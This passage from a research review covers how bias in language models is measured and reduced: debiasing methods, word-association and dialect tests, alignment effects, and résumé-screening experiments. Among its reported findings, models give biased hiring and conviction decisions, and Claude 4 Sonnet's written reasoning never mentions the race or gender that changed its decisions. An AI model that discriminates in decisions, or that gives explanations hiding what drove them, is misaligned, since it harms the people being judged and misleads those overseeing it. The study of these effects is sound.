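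Tokpo and colleagues had more success when they changed the biographies used for fine-tuning. Adding gender-swapped copies reduced the gap in true positive rates to 0.122, and to 0.116 when they started from the model debiased with data augmentation. They recommend combining the two kinds of intervention, though for biographies even these improvements are within the margins of error. Swapped copies had a much clearer effect on counterfactual fairness, alone bringing the average change down to 0.008.

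The link between benchmark scores and decisions is weak in other models too. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found this for word embeddings, and Steed and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for RoBERTa in 2022. Tokpo and colleagues object, however, that Steed and colleagues paired SentenceDebias with a form of the log probability score that does not suit it.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Three recent papers show how far testing has moved beyond these benchmarks. Liu and colleagues' method, BiasUnlearn, trains a model to make stereotyped sentences less probable and their anti-stereotyped counterparts more probable, while a penalty keeps its predictions on unrelated text close to the original. It lowered Llama 3's overall StereoSet score from 67.69 to 51.71. The model's language modeling score fell by only 0.4 points, so random guessing is unlikely to explain the improvement.

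Liu and colleagues' scores also call for caution because they trained on one part of StereoSet and tested on another, so the training and test items were of the same kind. During training, whenever the stereotype score for one type of bias fell below 50 on a small development set, the program swapped the two sets of sentences to push the score back up. This steered the final score toward 50. CrowS-Pairs scores also came close to 50, but they used a different saved version of each model for that benchmark.

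BiasUnlearn was tested more widely than most debiasing methods. On one benchmark of generated text, it halved the share of the Llama 3 assistant's continuations that GPT-4 judged to show gender bias, though the share hardly changed in conversations. Tests on question answering and dialogues of several turns also found less bias. These tests measure expressed bias, but the paper reports no probe, so it does not show whether the associations are gone from the model's representations.

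One experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that alignment training has little effect on this kind of bias. The Llama 3 assistant scored 66.04 on StereoSet, almost the same as the pretrained model's score. When they added the weight changes BiasUnlearn had made in the pretrained model to the assistant, its score fell to 50.75.

*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called HEIMAT. It first uses prompts to find which groups a model associates with a situation, then fine-tunes the model to make the same predictions whichever group the prompt mentions. With HEIMAT, BERT's gender score on CrowS-Pairs went from 58.01 to 50.00, and its SEAT effect size for gender went from 0.621 to 0.183.

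The evidence for HEIMAT is thinner than for BiasUnlearn. Lan and colleagues don't report results from a probe, a measure of bias in an application, perplexity on ordinary text, or StereoSet's language modeling score. They rely on language-understanding tasks to show that the model is undamaged. This is weak evidence for BERT, because fine-tuning may have repaired any damage. It is stronger for Llama 2, which they tested without fine-tuning. Its average score fell only from 52.31 to 52.00. BERT's bias score for age, which HEIMAT had not targeted, rose from 55.23 to 63.22.

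The comparison with older methods also probably contains an error. Lan and colleagues list BERT's StereoSet gender score after INLP as 67.25, but Meade and colleagues reported 57.25. The mistake would make INLP appear to increase a bias it had reduced.

The third paper, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026), comes closest to ruling out damage to the model as the explanation for a better score. It studied small models trained on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old may have encountered. Across 16 standard models, those with better grammar and basic knowledge tended to have higher bias scores (r = 0.753), and the correlation was similar across nine small models (r = 0.833). A method that makes a model less capable might therefore lower its bias score too.

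The small models take about 30 GPU-hours to train, compared with more than 500 for BERT, so Trhlik and colleagues could retrain them from scratch on altered text and include controls. In one experiment, they added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term, which enlarged the text by about 59%. For the control, they duplicated the same number of random sentences. Both models lost a similar amount of performance, but the bias score fell much further in the model trained with the swapped sentences.

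Deleting toxic sentences gave a similar result. It lowered the bias score considerably and performance slightly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences reduced performance as much but lowered the bias score less. Loss of ability alone therefore cannot explain either improvement.

Trhlik and colleagues measured bias only with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, partly because the small models they used cannot handle more demanding tests. They argue that debiasing before training changes a model's internal representations, whereas later fixes often only mask the bias. This is plausible, but they did not test it by probing the retrained models.

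## Testing chat models trained to avoid stereotypes

Before releasing a chat model, developers usually put it through alignment training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions and avoids harmful answers. This training discourages the model from agreeing with stereotypes, so asking about them directly is a weak test for bias. If the model disagrees that women are bad at managing people, the training has worked on questions of that kind, but the model might still favor men when asked to choose a manager.

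Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that GPT-4 made biased associations even though it did well on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people. It correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of the BBQ questions that didn't give enough information to answer. But when they asked it to write "black" or "white" after each of 16 words, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

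Psychologists call a test explicit if it asks people for their opinions, and implicit if it infers their associations from something harder to control, such as reaction times. Researchers use both terms for tests of chat models too. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) suggests calling the word test "indirect" instead, because "implicit" properly refers to automatic mental processing, and the test differs from a direct question only in how it elicits the answer.

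### Word association, decisions and dialect

In the word association test, the model receives a shuffled list of words from two categories, such as career and family, and writes one of two names after each. The score is

(share of career words paired with "Ben") + (share of family words paired with "Julia") − 1

Bai and colleagues' bias score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. In one reply about school subjects, GPT-4 paired five of seven sciences with "boy" and five of seven humanities with "girl", which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. Across eight models, they found consistent bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

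Sorting words is an artificial task, and a model that has to divide a list between two labels may just pick the most familiar rule, so Bai and colleagues also tested the models on decisions. In one task, the model wrote short profiles of a white and a Black job candidate and then recommended each for a job. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the white candidate as an executive and the Black candidate as a secretary. Bias was weaker in decisions than in word association, partly because the answers varied more. The models declined about 20% of the decision tasks but none of the word lists, which suggests that their training had not taught them to treat the lists as sensitive.

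In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models for racial bias using dialect, without mentioning race in the prompts. They gave the models texts in African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up") or Standard American English ("I am so happy when I wake up") and measured which adjectives each model expected in a description of the speaker. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English.

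Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. When race was named, the favorability ratings of the adjectives that the models associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. The ratings of the adjectives they associated with the dialect barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. However, the two models may also differ in other ways.

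Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, removed that uncertainty by doing the training themselves. They ran the dialect tests on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B before and after training on human preference data, and tried three training methods on Llama. The associations with dialect kept the same overall pattern, while those with named racial groups changed more easily. Llama linked both very favorable and very unfavorable traits to African American English, and neutral traits to Standard American English. Training on about 75,000 examples translated into African American English shifted the associations without changing this pattern.

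These results show that ordinary alignment data does little to reduce dialect bias, but they don't rule out that training could help. None of the data taught the models to judge speakers of the two dialects equally, and Barnhart and colleagues had the resources only for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights.

### "Black" as a race and as a color

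*Aligned but Blind*, by Sun, Mao and colleagues, goes further and argues that alignment training can make indirect bias worse. Sun and colleagues wrote 9,232 prompts about stereotypes of Black people as bad, guilty or armed. A direct prompt asks how far the model agrees that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet", and an indirect prompt of similar length and wording asks the model to pair the words itself. Llama 3 70B gave these results:

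| Measure | Before alignment training | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with stereotypes (target near 0%) | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| "Black" paired with negative words (target 50%) | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model treats "black" and "white" as colors, so the words don't trigger its safeguards against racial stereotypes. To test this in the smaller Llama 3 8B, they copied the model's internal activations for the two words from a pairing prompt into a question about whether a word refers to race or color. Activations from the aligned model pushed the answer towards color (0.188, where positive values mean color and negative values mean race), about as much as activations from prompts explicitly about color did (0.189). Activations for racially distinctive names pushed it towards race (−0.345). Activations from the pretrained model didn't clearly favor either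 meaning (−0.022).

They then made the 8B model represent race. Inserting activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" into its early layers reduced the share of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treat "black" and "white" as racial terms reduced it to 42.4%. Direct agreement with stereotypes fell too, though some versions of the fine-tuned model more often failed to give a clear answer.

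The first intervention tests the explanation more cleanly than the fine-tuning does. The fine-tuning examples also discussed unequal treatment, so they may have taught the model caution about race as well as a new reading of "black". Another weakness is that the aligned 8B model still agreed with 61.1% of the stereotypes in direct prompts, so it lacked the strong safeguards that the explanation assumes and that the 70B model seems to have.

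The 91.4% may also be a poor measure of racial bias. When the prompt specified that the words were colors, the aligned 70B model gave nearly the same result, 93.6%. Associations with the color could explain this, since English links black with gloom and guilt, and many revolvers are black. When the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the model paired negative words with the Black names only 38.5% of the time. If bias means an association with a social group, the names are the better measure, and they show no bias against Black people in this model.

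Sun and colleagues anticipate the objection and count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. This standard is reasonable for judging how a text affects readers, but poor for deciding what a model associates with Black people. Bai and colleagues also found less bias with African names than with the word "black", though they did find some with the names.

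Models mistaking group names for colors cannot explain every gap between direct and indirect tests. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, showed no bias when asked directly, yet mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish. Both terms explicitly name groups of people, so the models very likely recognized that the task was about people.

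### Gender before and after fine-tuning

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, used the same prompts to measure expressed and encoded bias. They fine-tuned three assistants of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, on over 12,000 examples built from bias datasets, including StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ. "Alignment" in their title refers to this extra training against gender bias.

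Each prompt was a neutral sentence such as "My friend is a nurse". The model continued it 60 times per profession, and a larger model labelled each continuation female, male or neutral. The score for a profession is

(female − male) / (female + male + neutral)

so −1 means always male and 1 means always female. For Llama, the score for "electrician" went from −0.90 to −0.17. A model can improve this score by balancing the genders or by not mentioning gender, and the fine-tuned models did write more neutral text.

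To measure encoded bias, Bouchouchi and colleagues found a gender direction in each layer and checked how widely the professions spread along it. Fine-tuning narrowed the spread, but it stayed wider than expected by chance, which they estimated from 200 random directions. The professions also kept their order. Their positions in the fine-tuned model predicted the original model's expressed bias about as well as their original positions did.

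A recoverable association does not prove that the model will act on it. The behavioral results are more worrying because an adversarial instruction brought the stereotypes back and the improvement did not carry over to every ordinary task. Llama's polarization, which measures how far apart the professions' scores lie, fell from 0.28 to 0.08 in reading exercises for learners of English but did not fall in bedtime stories about the same professions.

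Bouchouchi and colleagues also tried removing the gender direction from every layer of Llama as it generated text, without the extra fine-tuning. Polarization across professions dropped from 0.44 to 0.08. Hard debiasing uses the same subtraction, which had a marked effect on behavior here, probably because the model's layers had learned to use that direction and could not adapt to its absence. Bouchouchi and colleagues did not test whether a new probe could still recover the bias afterward.

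### Abstention and forced choices

Chat models often seem to improve by leaving gender out. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, tested 30 models from the Llama, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families and concluded that instruction tuning, a part of alignment training, mainly trains models to abstain. In some Gemma models, it changed more than half of the biased answers to ambiguous BBQ questions to "unknown". Stereotyped preferences reappeared, especially in small models, on UnQover, a question set that offers two answers and no "unknown".

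"Unknown" is the right answer to an ambiguous question, so learning to give it is a real improvement. The answer a model gives without that option matters for systems that have to choose, such as one that ranks applicants.

Llama 3.1 8B's answers became less stereotyped, so abstention does not explain all of its improvement. On questions where the text supplies the answer, its bias score fell from 31.37 to 4.78, on a scale where 100 means always stereotyped. That score counts only the cases where the model gives a definite answer. Its score on ambiguous questions also fell, from 18.59 to 1.38, but that score shrinks automatically as a model answers "unknown" more often. Llama 3.2 3B's score on ambiguous questions rose from 11.95 to 15.71 because its new abstentions replaced more anti-stereotyped answers than stereotyped ones.

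Jeong and colleagues also found that models' representations before and after tuning were very similar overall, with similarity scores above 0.94 out of 1. They infer that tuning suppresses stereotypes instead of removing them. The similarity score is weak evidence for this, because it compares whole representations and gender may take up only a small part of them. In Bouchouchi and colleagues' experiment, removing just one direction per layer greatly changed Llama's behavior.

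*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) draws a similar conclusion about politics. Before alignment training, Llama 3.1 8B completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". Afterwards it gave a neutral description of the policy. Tam used a probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in the model's activations, and scored 84 prompts along it. Alignment training shrank the range of scores to less than a quarter of its original size. Pushing activations towards partisan rhetoric changed the pretrained model's text but left the aligned model's text balanced.

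Tam concludes that alignment training disconnects partisan knowledge from the output without deleting it. But the probe was trained only on the aligned model, and Tam acknowledges that the pretrained model's scores therefore cannot be read as partisan. Comparing the two models thus cannot show that the same partisan structure existed before and after alignment training. The disconnection is also incomplete, because in earlier work that Tam cites, a push along the full partisan direction changed the aligned model's text.

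### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. In simple settings, the instruction kept gaps in interview rates between groups close to zero. The gaps grew to as much as 12% when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were all affected.

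These gaps consistently favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the reverse of what Bai and colleagues found for race in GPT-4's job recommendations. Karvonen and Marks suspected that diversity language in one company's description was causing the gaps, but the gaps persisted when they deleted it. Indirect tests therefore do not all reveal the same underlying prejudice, and the direction of a bias can depend on the model and the task.

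The models' explanations did not help detect the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Their remedy edits the model's activations at every layer. For an activation v and a direction u that separates two groups, it computes

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

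where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. Hard debiasing is the case where b is zero. The midpoint matters in practice, because setting the position to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit brought the gaps below 2.5%, and usually below 1%, in four open models. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership in a college's alumni network, even though Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using a separate set of artificial scenarios. The edited models scored 0.1 to 3.7 points lower on a general knowledge test. Karvonen and Marks could not apply the edit to the commercial models, and they did not probe the edited models for remaining information about race or gender.

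### Results on newer models

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and from commercial models released between 2022 and 2025. Studies of internal representations cover only open models, because outside researchers cannot see inside the commercial ones.

*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) includes smaller models from more recent commercial families. It compares BBQ-style questions that name a social group with questions that only imply it through a person's characteristics. On ambiguous questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.76 when the group was only implied, and the accuracy of Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5-mini fell further. All three models answered more often when they should have abstained, but their bias scores hardly changed, so the extra mistakes did not lean strongly towards the stereotypes. All eight open models, however, showed more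 bias when the group was only implied.

Reasoning before answering can help. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the word association test on 15 stereotypes with and without it:

| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
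| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, so the Claude result is better evidence. Reasoning had the largest effect on associations between race and guilt and almost none on those involving skin tone, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have so many uses unrelated to race. It did not reduce associations between ordinary words unrelated to social groups. This pattern suggests reasoning lets some models recognize a stereotype and correct for it, while the association itself remains.

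None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### Removing an association or controlling its use

Researchers disagree about whether a model should lose a stereotyped association or keep it without acting on it. Jeong and colleagues favor changing the representations, because a model that has learned to abstain can still give stereotyped answers to a new kind of prompt. The bedtime stories support their view, since stereotypes appeared there without anyone attacking the model. Retraining might also undo a learned restraint, as it did with the balanced biographies.

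The case for controlling this knowledge instead of erasing it is that a model needs some of it. A model cannot explain why a joke is sexist, or report that most nurses are women, without representing the associations involved. Karvonen and Marks therefore aim to stop race and gender from influencing a decision without erasing everything the model has learned about them. Sun and colleagues go further, arguing that a model has to notice race to avoid racial stereotypes.

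Part of the disagreement comes from conflating a model's concept of a group with its stereotypes about that group. Sun and colleagues strengthened the model's representation of race rather than its association between race and guilt. A model could in principle lose a stereotype about a group while keeping the concept of the group, but most erasure methods target the concept because groups are much easier to label than stereotypes.

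The better choice also depends on the use. A résumé-screening program has little need for a candidate's gender, so removing that information from its decisions does little harm. A general assistant has to discuss gender, so its developers have to rely more on control. Testing that control in one format cannot show that it will work in another.
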